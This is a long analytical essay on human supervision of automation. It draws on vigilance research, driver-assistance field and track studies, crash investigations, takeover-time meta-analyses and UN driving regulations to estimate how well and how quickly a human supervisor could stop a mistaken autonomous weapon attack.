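Designers keep giving people the job of monitoring machines, even though people do it badly. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about industrial plants that run continuous processes. In her account, designers see the human operator as unreliable, so they automate everything they can and leave the operator with the tasks they don't know how to automate. The operator's remaining job is to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. Automation removes the easy parts of the work and can make the difficult parts harder.

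It is hard to keep watching a display on which very little happens. Mackworth's participants detected fewer signals after half an hour, though they did not stop detecting them. Bainbridge overstated this finding when she cited his work to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot watch such a display for more than about half an hour. She argued more convincingly that if an alarm does the monitoring, somebody still has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a written log doesn't solve this, because people can copy down numbers without taking them in.

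Taking over is also difficult. Skills fade without practice, so an experienced operator who has spent months monitoring may be clumsy in an emergency. Operators also need a sense of what the process has been doing, and some who control plants by hand arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get it. A person who has to step in suddenly doesn't have that time.

Bainbridge's argument about checking a machine's decisions matters most for weapons. If a computer decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. But if the designers installed the computer because they thought human judgment was not good enough, it is unclear why the operator's judgment should prevail. Bainbridge concluded that the monitor "has been given an impossible task".

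This argument seems too pessimistic when the supervisor has information the machine lacks. A supervisor who has just heard on the radio that a school is evacuating along a certain road can stop an attack there, even if they are no better than the software at recognising vehicles. The argument is much stronger when both rely on the same blurred image and the software interprets it more accurately.

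### Too much effort or too little to do

Psychologists agree that people get worse at watching over time, but not on why. In the September 2026 editorial *Advances in vigilance research*, Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek called this decline one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology and said that explaining it is still a central problem after more than 75 years.

One theory is that watching is hard work because the watcher has to concentrate without a pause, which uses up limited mental resources faster than they can recover. Performance does decline more steeply in some experiments when the task is more demanding, and lack of sleep makes the decline worse. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* describes experiments in which people got worse faster when they also had to hold locations in memory, which suggests that watching and remembering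 draw on the same mental resources.

The rival theory is that watching is too easy, so people get bored and miss the signal because they are thinking about something else. Hemmerich and colleagues cite studies in which people did worse on an undemanding task than on two tasks at once, reported more stray thoughts as the session went on, and improved when researchers made the task more engaging. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to rare targets in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10 or 50 percent of trials, and concluded that people miss rare targets mainly because their minds wander.

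Both theories could be true, each for different jobs. In one experiment, performance fell when mental load was low or high but held steady in between, although researchers have not always been able to repeat this result. Another theory is that people's mental resources stay constant but their control over them weakens, so more and more of their attention goes to unrelated thoughts.

How an army should design the supervisor's job depends on which theory is right. If watching exhausts people, supervisors need short shifts and less to do, whereas if it bores them, they need more to do. But Parasuraman's participants neglected the software precisely when they had other tasks, so extra work might keep a supervisor awake while drawing their eyes away from the weapon. Work that requires looking at the targets, such as describing each one before the weapon attacks, would avoid some of this conflict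 if there were time for it.

### Does the decline happen outside the laboratory?

Some researchers doubt that these findings carry over to real jobs. The psychologist Peter Hancock argues that the vigilance decrement is largely a product of the experiments, in which researchers impose a dull task that participants have no reason to care about. In one study that supports this doubt, people reading mammograms did not get worse at spotting signs of cancer over time. Hemmerich and colleagues suggest that the stakes may explain this, since missing a cancer matters far more than missing a pointer jump.

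Complicated displays also produce mixed results. The National Academies chapter describes experiments in which people monitored 6 to 36 sources for hours with little or no decline, although they missed many signals throughout. Practice may also help, since people in another experiment who had practised until detection became automatic performed steadily for the whole session. The smooth downward curve is a group average that few individuals follow closely.

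Driving is a useful test because it is an ordinary activity, but Cabrall et al. (2016) found little overlap between the classic vigilance experiments and the tasks used to study drivers. Experiments on automated driving have since narrowed the gap. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton had people watch for road hazards for 40 minutes in a simulated automated car. The share of hazards they detected dropped steeply during the drive, and their reactions slowed. They also rated the job as demanding and stressful, which fits the theory that attention lapses because watching is hard work better than the theory that it lapses because watching is too easy.

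The same team then studied 60 licensed drivers, whose detection of hazards also worsened with time (Rice University, 2019). Even in the first 10 minutes, drivers spotted at best about 88 percent of the hazards, according to Rice Magazine. After 40 minutes their performance had fallen by as much as 21 percent, according to Auto Dealer Today's *Study: Danger of Driverless Vehicles Grows With Time* (2019). A shorter shift would not have prevented the misses in the first 10 minutes.

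A long, dull drive might wear people down even without automation. Greenlee's group compared automated with manual driving in a 2022 experiment and found that drivers' detection of dangerously stopped cars worsened more when the car drove itself. Drivers in the automated car also raised more false alarms, so they had become worse at telling a dangerously stopped car from a harmless one, not simply more cautious about raising an alarm.

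The decline in attention looks real outside the classic experiments, but its size varies a great deal with the task. Knowing that hazards are coming probably makes drivers in a simulator more attentive than drivers on a real road, while knowing that nobody will get hurt probably makes them less attentive.

### Watching a weapon

Supervising a weapon could combine most of the conditions that make people inattentive: long watches, very rare errors, a machine that behaves consistently, and other work to do. A gun crew might wait weeks for an engagement and never see the gun choose a wrong target. Mackworth's test was easier in that respect, because a signal came every 100 seconds on average.

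Combat is more dangerous than a laboratory, which could help or hurt a supervisor's attention. Hemmerich and colleagues describe attention as working best at a moderate level of arousal, the body's general readiness to react. A drowsy person takes in too little, and an over-excited one reacts to everything without focusing on the task. The threat of attack may therefore make a bored supervisor more alert, while an actual attack may make the same person over-excited. Lost sleep, noise and heat would add to the strain on crews near the fighting. A supervisor at a distant base may feel little danger.

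The experience of Mackworth's radar crews suggests that we can't rely on danger to keep people alert. They were at war, and a submarine they missed could go on to sink Allied ships, but they still missed more as the hours passed. The evidence from mammogram readers suggests that high stakes can help. A reasonable guess is that high stakes reduce the problem without removing it, but by how much is unknown.

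To help supervisors stay alert, an army can rotate them every half hour and tell them about errors they missed, which the clock test suggests would work. It can also insert simulated errors so that supervisors see mistakes more often. But Bainbridge warned against artificially making a machine fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. A weapon's supervisor might also mistake a real error for a drill.

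None of these measures helps a weapon's supervisor recognise mistakes that nobody has described in advance, whereas participants in Mackworth's clock test knew exactly what a double jump looked like. Some of a weapon's mistakes, such as an attack on a civilian whom the software has labelled a fighter, may look on the screen just like a correct attack.

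## How attentive are drivers using driver assistance?

Most participants in the laboratory experiments watched a machine for an hour or two as an assigned task. Drivers using driver assistance do a similar job for months, on roads they know, and can be killed if they do it badly. Researchers have put cameras in these drivers' cars to see how they behave. Much of this work comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, and its partners at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

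### A month in a borrowed Volvo

Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), in *Rinse and repeat*, analysed video of 29 Boston-area commuters who each drove a borrowed 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car's Pilot Assist system kept it in its lane and at a set distance from the vehicle in front. Drivers were supposed to keep their hands on the wheel, and the car warned them if a sensor detected no steering for too long.

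Analysts marked, second by second, when a driver in the video was doing something else with their hands, such as holding a phone, eating, grooming or pressing dashboard buttons, and when both hands were off the wheel. They counted only highway driving above 25 mph, which left about 139 hours.

Volvo dealers updated the cars' software twice during the trial, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups. Group A drove before either update. Group B drove after the first, which kept the automatic steering on with fewer interruptions. Group C drove after the second, which made the warnings more insistent. The table gives the share of driving time each group spent on other activities.

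| Group | Unassisted, weeks 1–2 | Unassisted, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% |
| B | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% |
| C | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% |

Drivers in groups A and B were wary at first, and did fewer other things while driving with Pilot Assist than without it. By the second fortnight, their distraction with the system on had more than tripled, as the idea of automation complacency predicts.

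Group C was distracted from the start. The researchers had recruited its members because they drove more on highways, and had told them mainly about the system's benefits, while groups A and B had heard more about its limits. These differences or the software might explain the result, but the researchers could not separate their effects. Still, it is discouraging that the group with the most insistent warnings was also the most distracted.

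The numbers for groups A and B are unreliable, because those 20 people together used Pilot Assist for less than six hours. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), which announced the results, also slightly overstates them by saying that all three groups were more distracted with the system than without it. For A and B, that was true only in the second two weeks. The analysts recorded what people did with their hands, so their figures are better evidence of how drivers use the freedom that comes with the system than of how many hazards they miss, since a driver eating a sandwich may still see a car braking ahead.

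### Learning to satisfy the sensor

Tesla's Autopilot, the best-known driver assistance system, used to check attention only through the steering wheel. If the sensor detected no turning force, a blue light flashed and the screen displayed a message to move the wheel slightly. A driver who ignored this for about 15 seconds usually heard a beep, then more beeps, and finally a continuous tone as the car slowed down and disabled Autopilot for the rest of the trip. The driver could stop the warnings by nudging the wheel or turning a dial on it.

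Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, recorded 14 people who had never used driver assistance as they drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. The drivers covered 12,161 miles on Autopilot and set off 3,858 reminders to pay attention, about one every three miles. For each reminder and the ten seconds before and after it, analysts coded the video frame by frame for where the driver was looking, how many hands were on the wheel, and what else the driver was doing.

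Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of initial reminders rose by 26 percent, while the rate at which reminders escalated fell by 64 percent. Drivers had learned how long they could ignore a reminder before it escalated. In the seconds around the initial reminders, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points and the share spent looking away from the road rose by 9 points. After a reminder stopped, drivers took their hands off the wheel again about a second sooner than in the first week. IIHS president David Harkey said that if you train people to think that paying attention means "nudging the steering wheel every few seconds", they will do exactly that.

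The reminders had some effect. Long lapses became shorter, and only one of the 16 lockouts came in the final week. One driver had 12 of the lockouts and also became quicker to respond. Mueller and colleagues conclude that firm safeguards can shape behaviour, which seems right but incomplete. Long lapses are more dangerous than short ones, but as IIHS points out, short lapses may become so frequent that the attention between them is of little use.

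In about half of the cases, the driver already had a hand on the wheel but was not turning it enough, so a reminder does not prove inattention. The analysts coded only the moments around reminders, so nobody knows how attentive these 14 people were for the rest of each trip.

### Looking at the obstacle and hitting it

Even a driver who passes every such check may fail to step in. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) tested 106 Volvo employees on a Swedish test track. Each was told to supervise a self-driving car, and override it if necessary, as it followed another car at up to 70 km/h. The car drove almost perfectly for half an hour. Then the car in front swerved, revealing a stationary inflatable car or a full garbage bag about three seconds ahead. Drivers could also have glimpsed the obstacle several seconds earlier, as they came round a curve.

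In the first experiment, 30 drivers received no attention reminders, and the car braked for the obstacle by itself. More than a third of the drivers looked away from the road for over eight seconds at least once, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared.

The other 76 drivers received warnings whenever they looked away for too long, and their car did not brake. The warnings kept them looking at the road more than 90 percent of the time shortly before the obstacle appeared, but 21 of them (28 percent) hit it.

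Training drivers and requiring them to keep their hands on the wheel did not solve the problem either. Sixty of the 76 drivers had half an hour of training, with videos, in which they were told that the car would not detect objects in the road, and 16 of them crashed. Half of the 60 also had to keep their hands on the wheel. Nine of those 30 crashed, compared with seven of the other 30.

Many of the drivers who crashed said they had not intervened because they trusted the car. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) used the recordings of the same 76 people to compare them by how much they had trusted the car to handle the obstacle. Of the 46 with high trust, 21 crashed, while none of the 26 with low trust did. About a third of the drivers who crashed never touched the wheel. However, drivers rated their trust afterwards, so some who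 had just hit a garbage bag may have exaggerated it to explain the crash.

These results distinguish seeing an obstacle from deciding to brake for it, both of which "attentive" can mean. An obstacle ahead is reason enough to brake when you are driving, but when you are supervising, it is a reason to brake only if the car is not about to do so itself. If the car has handled everything for half an hour, you have good grounds to expect that it will handle this too. The only evidence that it won't is that it hasn't started braking, and by the time that becomes obvious it may be too late. In terms of signal detection theory, these drivers could see the signal clearly but needed more evidence before they would act on it.

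*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a 2026 simulator experiment, reports similar evidence. Drivers began to avoid a hazard significantly later with driver assistance than when driving themselves, although there was little reliable difference in how soon they first looked at it.

The test track may have made the drivers too relaxed. There was no other traffic, researchers sat in the back seat, and some participants said they had assumed a controlled test would not be dangerous. The 28 percent figure could therefore be too high for real roads.

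### What investigators found after real crashes

A real crash in January 2018 happened in almost the same way. A Tesla on Autopilot was following another vehicle on a freeway in Culver City, California, when that vehicle changed lanes and revealed a parked fire truck. The Tesla sped up and hit the truck at about 31 mph. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB found that Autopilot had been on for nearly 14 minutes, and that the wheel sensor had detected the driver's hands for only 51 seconds of that time.

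In an earlier crash, in May 2016 near Williston, Florida, a truck turned across the path of a Tesla on Autopilot. Neither the driver nor the car braked, and the driver died. The sensor had detected his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds in 37 minutes. The figures for both crashes probably understate how often the drivers were holding the wheel, because many of Mueller's reminders came when a hand was already on it. But the truck in Williston was in view long enough that a driver watching the road should have reacted.

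In both cases, the NTSB cited the driver's over-reliance on Autopilot and Tesla's design, which had let the driver stop paying attention for so long. NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* concludes from crashes like these that sensing the driver's contact with the steering wheel is an inadequate way to check attention. The agency has asked federal regulators to write a performance standard for driver monitoring systems and make the systems mandatory.

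Another agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has the power to force a recall. It began investigating Autopilot in August 2021, after several Teslas had hit emergency vehicles parked at the roadside. It had enough data on 109 head-on or front-end crashes to judge what the driver could have seen. In 59 of them, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds before the crash. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's checks on the driver were too weak, given how much of the driving it let the driver hand over.

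Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 and sent them new software with more prominent alerts and stricter checks. When NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024, it opened another into whether this remedy was good enough. Cars with the new software had continued to crash, and owners had to switch on part of the remedy themselves and could switch it off again.

Ford's BlueCruise monitors the driver with a camera and allows hands-free driving on mapped highways. NHTSA opened an investigation in April 2024, after two Fords using the system hit stationary vehicles at night, killing three people. In January 2025 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the stage that can lead to a recall. It is unclear whether NHTSA had finished this investigation, or the one into Tesla's remedy, by late 2026.

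Tesla also sells a more ambitious system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which handles city streets but still needs the driver to watch the road. According to Condon (2026), in *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*, NHTSA had two broad investigations of it under way in July 2026:

- One covers 3.2 million cars and began with crashes in fog and other poor visibility, in which the system had not warned drivers to take over. NHTSA raised it to an engineering analysis in spring 2026.
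- The other, from 2025, covers 58 reports of cars breaking traffic laws, which led to more than a dozen crashes and nearly two dozen injuries.

The fog crashes are the most relevant to supervising a weapon. If the drivers were waiting for a warning that never came, they made omission errors when the system was least able to detect its surroundings.

### Would a better camera help?

An occasional nudge of the wheel is less likely to fool a camera that tracks the driver's face than a sensor in the steering wheel. There is also fairly good evidence that such a camera can change where drivers look. In the Volvo track experiments, a researcher watching live video stood in for the camera software. None of the 16 drivers in the second experiment, who got reminders, looked away for more than eight seconds, compared with 11 of the 30 who got no reminders.

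It is much less certain whether the reminders prevent crashes. Victor and colleagues could not say how many drivers would have crashed without them, because in the experiment without reminders the car braked by itself. The reminders may have prevented some crashes, but 28 percent of drivers still crashed.

Carmakers' own monitoring also has gaps. In IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, engineers covered the camera lens, hid the driver's face, looked down, and took their hands off the wheel to see whether each system would refuse to start or raise an alert. None of the 14 systems met all the monitoring requirements. Ford's BlueCruise came very close, but NHTSA began investigating it after two crashes that killed three people. Two crashes don't show that Ford's monitoring does nothing. But a camera can confirm only that a driver's face is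 turned to the road, so it would not have flagged the Volvo drivers who hit the garbage bag.

Another approach is to keep the driver doing some of the work. Some systems switch off automatic steering as soon as the driver turns the wheel, while others let the driver and the system steer together. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* describes a survey of 1,260 owners, in which those whose systems allowed shared steering reported fewer hands-off habits. People who like to steer may choose those cars, and self-reports are weaker evidence than video. Still, shared steering addresses the failure in the Volvo experiments better than a reminder does, because a driver who is steering has less reason to wait for the car to act.

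### Are these drivers any worse than the rest of us?

Defenders of driver assistance object that none of these crash counts has a fair comparison, since unassisted drivers also text, doze off and hit parked trucks. Ford says its customers have now driven a billion miles hands-free (Dnistran, *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*). The US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so a billion miles of average driving would result in about a dozen deaths.

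That comparison is biased in Ford's favor because BlueCruise works hands-free only on highways, which are the safest roads, and only in fairly new cars. A fair test would compare similar drivers in similar cars on the same roads, with the system on and off. Crash records are also poor. IIHS reported in August 2026 that police usually fail to note phone use in them. In June a Tesla in Katy, Texas, hit a house and killed a woman inside. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on. Condon reports that, according to federal investigators, he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator to the floor.

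Insurance claims allow a better comparison, since insurers cover large numbers of similar cars with and without a given feature. IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, found that features which warn or brake in an emergency clearly reduce claims, but found little evidence that driver assistance prevents further crashes. Some of its apparent benefit may not come from the system, because part of that benefit would have to come from crashes avoided on residential streets, where drivers seldom switch it on.

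A small harm or a small benefit would not show up in these data, because people with driver assistance leave it off much of the time. Even on highways, the Volvo volunteers drove without it more than three fifths of the time. So the objection is largely right. There is no good evidence that driver assistance makes driving either more dangerous overall or much safer.

Insurance claims reflect the performance of the car and driver together. A car that holds its lane steadily could make up for a driver who looks away more often, so the number of crashes could stay the same even though the driver was catching fewer of the machine's mistakes. Governments that rely on a supervisor to catch a weapon's mistakes need to know how often the person steps in when the machine is wrong. The track experiments provide a rough estimate of this, but insurance claims do not. The 28 percent miss rate for a large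 obstacle directly ahead is much higher than most people would accept from a safeguard.

### Soldiers are not commuters

A weapon's supervisor is on duty, trained and observed, unlike a commuter, so it would be unfair to assume that a missile crew will be as inattentive as a driver eating breakfast while using driver assistance.

Training and observation did not prevent these failures, however. Drivers on the test track had been told which kind of obstacle their car would miss, and researchers sat behind them. The volunteers in the month-long trials knew that cameras were filming them. But neither group had anyone who would react if they drifted off. A military crew could have such a supervisor, provided that the supervisor actually watches, which Uber's managers rarely did. Military training also lasts much longer than half an hour and can include repeated practice in overruling the machine.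 The drivers instead spent 30 minutes with a system that made almost no mistakes, which gave them practice in trusting it and seems to have outweighed what they had heard in the classroom.

If an army checks its supervisors' attention with a button to press every minute or a camera that tracks their eyes, they will probably learn to satisfy the check with as little effort as possible, as Mueller's Tesla drivers did within a few weeks. Discipline may slow this down, but the drivers adapted mostly out of convenience, and soldiers on a dull watch have the same motive.

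Carmakers can also remove the need for a supervisor, which governments cannot do with weapons. Victor and colleagues suggested that designers should either make clear that the driver is in charge or build a car that does not need one. Some companies have done the second, and IIHS reported in July 2026 that Waymo's driverless cars crash 68 percent less often than human drivers. A good enough machine makes a supervisor unnecessary if the only aim is to avoid collisions. But a weapon's supervisor is also there to supply moral judgment, so even a more accurate weapon needs one.

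All but one of the 76 Volvo drivers kept their eyes on the road in the last two seconds before the obstacle. An army should therefore judge its supervisors by how often they stop a wrong attack in realistic exercises, rather than by where they look.

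## How long does a person need to take over?

The Volvo drivers on the test track had about three seconds to avoid the obstacle, and an attentive operator in Tempe would have had two to four seconds. Whether that is enough depends on how long a person takes to go from watching a machine to correcting it. Researchers have measured this in more than a hundred driving experiments. Most of the experiments involved cars more automated than the Volvos and Teslas sold with driver assistance. In these "conditionally automated" cars, Level 3 on the industry's scale, the driver may stop watching the road but must take back control when the car signals.

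### The stages of a takeover

Suppose a car is steering itself along a motorway when it detects a broken-down truck and sounds a chime. The driver has to go through six stages to take over, and a weapon's supervisor would go through similar ones.

| Stage | Driver | Weapon's supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Hears the chime | Spots something odd on the video feed |
| Look | Looks up from a phone | Finds the target on the screen |
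| Understand | Realises that the truck is not moving | Realises that the "fighter" is a farmer with a shovel |
| Decide | Chooses between braking and changing lanes | Chooses to stop the attack |
| Act | Takes the wheel or presses the brake | Presses the abort button |
| Regain stable control | Settles the car in its lane | Checks that the weapon has turned away, and where it is heading |

Takeover time covers at most the first five stages. It runs from the car's request, or from the dangerous event itself, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. Many experimenters stop timing when the driver has turned the steering wheel by 2 degrees or pressed the brake pedal a tenth of the way down. A driver who brakes hard in alarm and only then works out what is happening therefore has a very short takeover time. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*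 (2026) similarly notes in its review of earlier work that takeover time alone does not show whether a takeover was safe, because safety also depends on how well the driver understood the situation.

### What 129 studies found

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all in driving simulators. The studies yielded 520 average takeover times, one for each condition tested. The mean of those averages was 2.72 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds.

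That standard deviation measures how much the experiments' averages differed, not how much people differ. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In one of the fastest experiments, participants braked as soon as they saw a bright red stop sign, while in the slowest they had a 60-second countdown.

To find out what makes takeovers faster or slower, Zhang and colleagues compared conditions within the same study:

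| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available, against less | 1.35 s slower |
| Holding a device such as a phone, against not holding one | 1.33 s slower |
| Eyes closed, against alert* | 1.19 s slower |
| Other traffic nearby, against none* | 0.49 s slower |
| Hands-free visual task, against no task | 0.29 s slower |
| Able to expect the request, against not* | 0.54 s faster |
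| Any takeover request, against none | 0.58 s faster |
| Second takeover, against first | 1.00 s faster |
| Sound or vibration, against a visual signal alone* | 1.41 s faster |

*Five or fewer studies.

Urgency had one of the largest effects. When a crash was at most 8 seconds away, or the experimenters had told people to react as fast as they could, the average takeover times had a mean of 2.25 seconds. When there was no hurry, the mean was 3.95 seconds. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing how fast drivers can take over from how fast they are motivated to. Drivers with time to spare use it to check their mirrors or adjust their seat before they take the wheel, so they may be slow because they are being careful.

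The effect of a phone seems to be mostly physical. Zhang's earlier work found that moving the arms from another task to the wheel takes longer than noticing and understanding the warning. A supervisor whose finger rests beside an abort button would save most of that time. The results for warnings also apply fairly directly to weapon supervisors, since a person looking elsewhere can easily miss a light on a screen.

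Some of these times are probably too short for real drivers. Most of the studies tested the same people several times, and people are about a second faster the second time. A driver who has never had to take over before would be closer to the first-time figure.

### Why the average is the wrong target

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, measured takeovers without an emergency. They put 26 people in a simulated car at 70 mph and asked them to take control at random intervals of 30 to 45 seconds, according to The Engineer's *UK team flags importance of transition time for driverless cars*. The fastest response took 1.9 seconds and the slowest 25.7. Eriksson and Stanton criticised designers for planning handovers around the mean or median response time. They wanted attention to shift to the whole range of response times, according to University of Southampton's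 *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017).

The average takeover time is a poor guide to the slow takeovers, which cause the crashes. In an invented example, a car asks its driver for help 100 times. The driver takes 3 seconds in 90 cases and 12 seconds in the other 10, for an average of 3.9 seconds. If the designer allows 7 seconds, well above the average, 10 of the 100 takeovers still come too late. If a better chime then saves half a second in each of the 90 fast cases, the average falls to 3.45 seconds, but the same 10 takeovers are still late.

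Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found that most people take over fairly quickly while a minority take much longer. Experimenters commonly give distracted drivers 7 seconds, but some of the reviewed studies concluded that drivers had a poor grasp of the situation after 7 seconds, or that most drivers on real roads might need longer.

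Eriksson and Stanton's drivers had no reason to hurry and would probably have moved faster with a truck in front of them, so the study does not show that a car must always allow 25.7 seconds. The emergency experiments, on the other hand, underestimate takeover time, because participants who never responded had no time to include in the average. Zhang and colleagues point out that accidents may come from such extreme cases, for example a driver who has fallen asleep, and that their analysis cannot show how much time would be safe. So there is no good estimate of how long the slowest people take in an emergency.

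Drivers may also take a very early request to take over for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues conclude that extra time improves results only up to a point. They propose that the car predict each driver's takeover time from signs such as where the driver is looking, then add a margin.

### After the hands are back on the wheel

The margin has to cover the sixth stage, which lasts longer than the other five. In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) analysed 37 people who drove a simulated motorway at the University of Leeds. The automation switched off every six minutes on one drive, and on another when the driver had looked away from the road for 10 seconds or more. In both cases, drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again.

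Drivers controlled the car better when the automation switched off on a predictable schedule, which would not happen in an emergency. From about 10 seconds after the switch-off, they steered more steadily and kept their eyes more consistently on the road. Drivers who had been looking away when the automation switched off were still shifting their gaze about well into the first minute.

A driver doesn't need 35 to 40 seconds to avoid a crash, since wobbling within a lane for half a minute is usually harmless. A better guide comes from Liang and colleagues, who reviewed studies that recommended time budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. Takeover times averaged 2.65 seconds, and when Liang and colleagues subtracted them from the recommended budgets, an average of 6 seconds remained. On these figures, about two thirds of the time a driver needs comes after experimenters stop timing.

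Some drivers never complete the last stage of taking over. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites an experiment in which people braked but did nothing else to avoid the collision. It also cites other researchers who found some situations so hard to recover from that they recommended stopping the car automatically, without asking the driver to take over.

Cars on sale can give drivers far less time than any of these budgets. In road tests from 2025, two cars drifted out of their lanes when they reached the limits of their steering systems. One car's request for the driver to take over came about 0.56 seconds before it left the lane, and the other's came 0.47 seconds before, according to *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*. Both times are shorter than the fastest average in Zhang's collection. A driver could have prevented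 the drift only by noticing it without the car's help.

### What a car must do if nobody responds

Regulators have not tried to find a single correct takeover time. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping, in which a car drives itself within its lane at up to 130 km/h on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between opposing traffic. It has been in force since January 2021, and the United Nations (2020) treaty record lists 57 parties to it.

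The car must ask the driver to take over early enough for a safe handover, and keep driving while it waits. If the driver does not respond, the warnings must become stronger within 4 seconds. No sooner than 10 seconds after the request, the car begins what the regulation calls a "minimum risk manoeuvre". It switches on its hazard lights and slows to a halt in the safest place it can reach, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared, less than half of what a car can manage on a dry road. It then stays there until the driver moves it. After a severe failure, the car may begin the manoeuvre immediately.

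At 130 km/h a car covers about 360 metres in 10 seconds and needs roughly another 160 to stop if it brakes at about 4 m/s². When the end of an automated stretch is predictable, such as at a motorway exit, the car must alert the driver to take over more than half a kilometre beforehand, so that it can stop before that point even if the driver is unconscious. For a hazard it could not foresee, it must alert the driver as soon as it detects the problem. If a collision is imminent, it must brake hard or swerve by itself.

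The car must also check beforehand that the driver is available to respond. It looks for signs such as blinking, conscious movement or use of the controls, and must have detected at least two of them in the last 30 seconds. If it has not, it warns the driver, and if the driver does not react suitably within 15 seconds, it asks them to take over.

These rules work even though nobody knows how long the slowest driver needs, because the 10 seconds give most people a fair chance to respond and the car stops if the driver doesn't. Experimenters have tried a similar arrangement with sleeping drivers. In *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, the simulated car raised the driver's seat, sounded repeated warnings for 30 seconds and then stopped.

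Newer rules keep this principle. In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for cars that do all of the driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). Under these rules, a system that relies on a person as a fallback must bring the car to a safe state if that person does not respond, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the car security company AUTOCRYPT. A matching draft UN regulation will count as adopted at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object (United Nations, 2026).

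### A time budget for a weapon

A weapon's supervisor has a time budget too, and simple arithmetic gives its size:

time available = (distance to the target ÷ closing speed) − delays

The distance is measured from the moment the supervisor could first see that something is wrong. The delays are the time it takes the picture to reach the supervisor, the abort command to reach the weapon, and the weapon to turn away or destroy itself.

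In an invented example, a weapon is 1,000 metres from a target and closing at 100 metres per second, so it will hit in 10 seconds. The video arrives 1 second late, the command takes half a second to travel, and the weapon needs 1.5 seconds to turn away. That is 3 seconds of delays, which leaves 7 seconds to notice the mistake, understand it, judge whether to stop the attack and press the button. Small changes in the numbers make a great difference, even with the same delays:

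| Distance | Closing speed | Time to impact | Left for the supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 100 m/s | 10 s | 7 s |
| 1,000 m | 30 m/s | 33 s | 30 s |
| 1,000 m | 300 m/s | 3.3 s | 0.3 s |
| 3,000 m | 100 m/s | 30 s | 27 s |
| 400 m | 100 m/s | 4 s | 1 s |

The last row could describe the same attack as the first. If a child runs towards the target when the weapon is 400 metres away, the supervisor has 1 second to deal with the child, however long they have been watching. If the child appears, or a fighter surrenders, when the weapon is within 300 metres, no supervisor can stop the weapon.

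Better warnings can help only a little with this. The largest gain from a warning in Zhang's collection was about 1.4 seconds, whereas spotting the problem a kilometre earlier would add 10 seconds in the invented example. Zhang and colleagues similarly recommended longer-range sensors for cars, so that drivers have enough time.

Experimenters also commonly give distracted drivers seven seconds to take over, but a weapon supervisor's task is easier in some ways and harder in others. It is physically easier, because the supervisor only has to press a button and the weapon's own software can carry out the abort. The supervisor may also be watching the screen already. But 486 of the 520 averages in Zhang's collection come from conditions in which the car prompted the driver to take over. A weapon that has mistaken a farmer for a fighter has detected no problem to report, so the supervisor has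 to notice the error unaided. The driver's decision is also simpler, as it was in Tempe. Whether anyone can make a moral judgment about an attack in a few seconds is a separate question. The driving studies can therefore suggest a minimum of several seconds, because a supervisor will rarely need less time for a difficult decision than a driver needs for an obvious one.

Many attacks allow far more time. Staff planning a strike on a fixed building may have days to study it, though somebody still needs to look again before impact in case the facts have changed. A loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds something to attack, may stay in the air for many minutes, but this gives the supervisor time only if the munition pauses between choosing a target and diving at it. If it dives as soon as it finds a match, from 1,000 metres away at 100 metres per second, the supervisor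 has the same 7 seconds as before, after perhaps half an hour of watching nothing happen.

### When could waiting be the default?

A car stops if its driver fails to respond, but an on-the-loop weapon strikes if its supervisor fails to respond. If the invented 100 requests for help were instead 100 wrong targets, and supervisors with 7 seconds to spare reacted as the drivers did, the 10 slow responses would lead to 10 attacks on the wrong people rather than 10 cars stopped on the hard shoulder.

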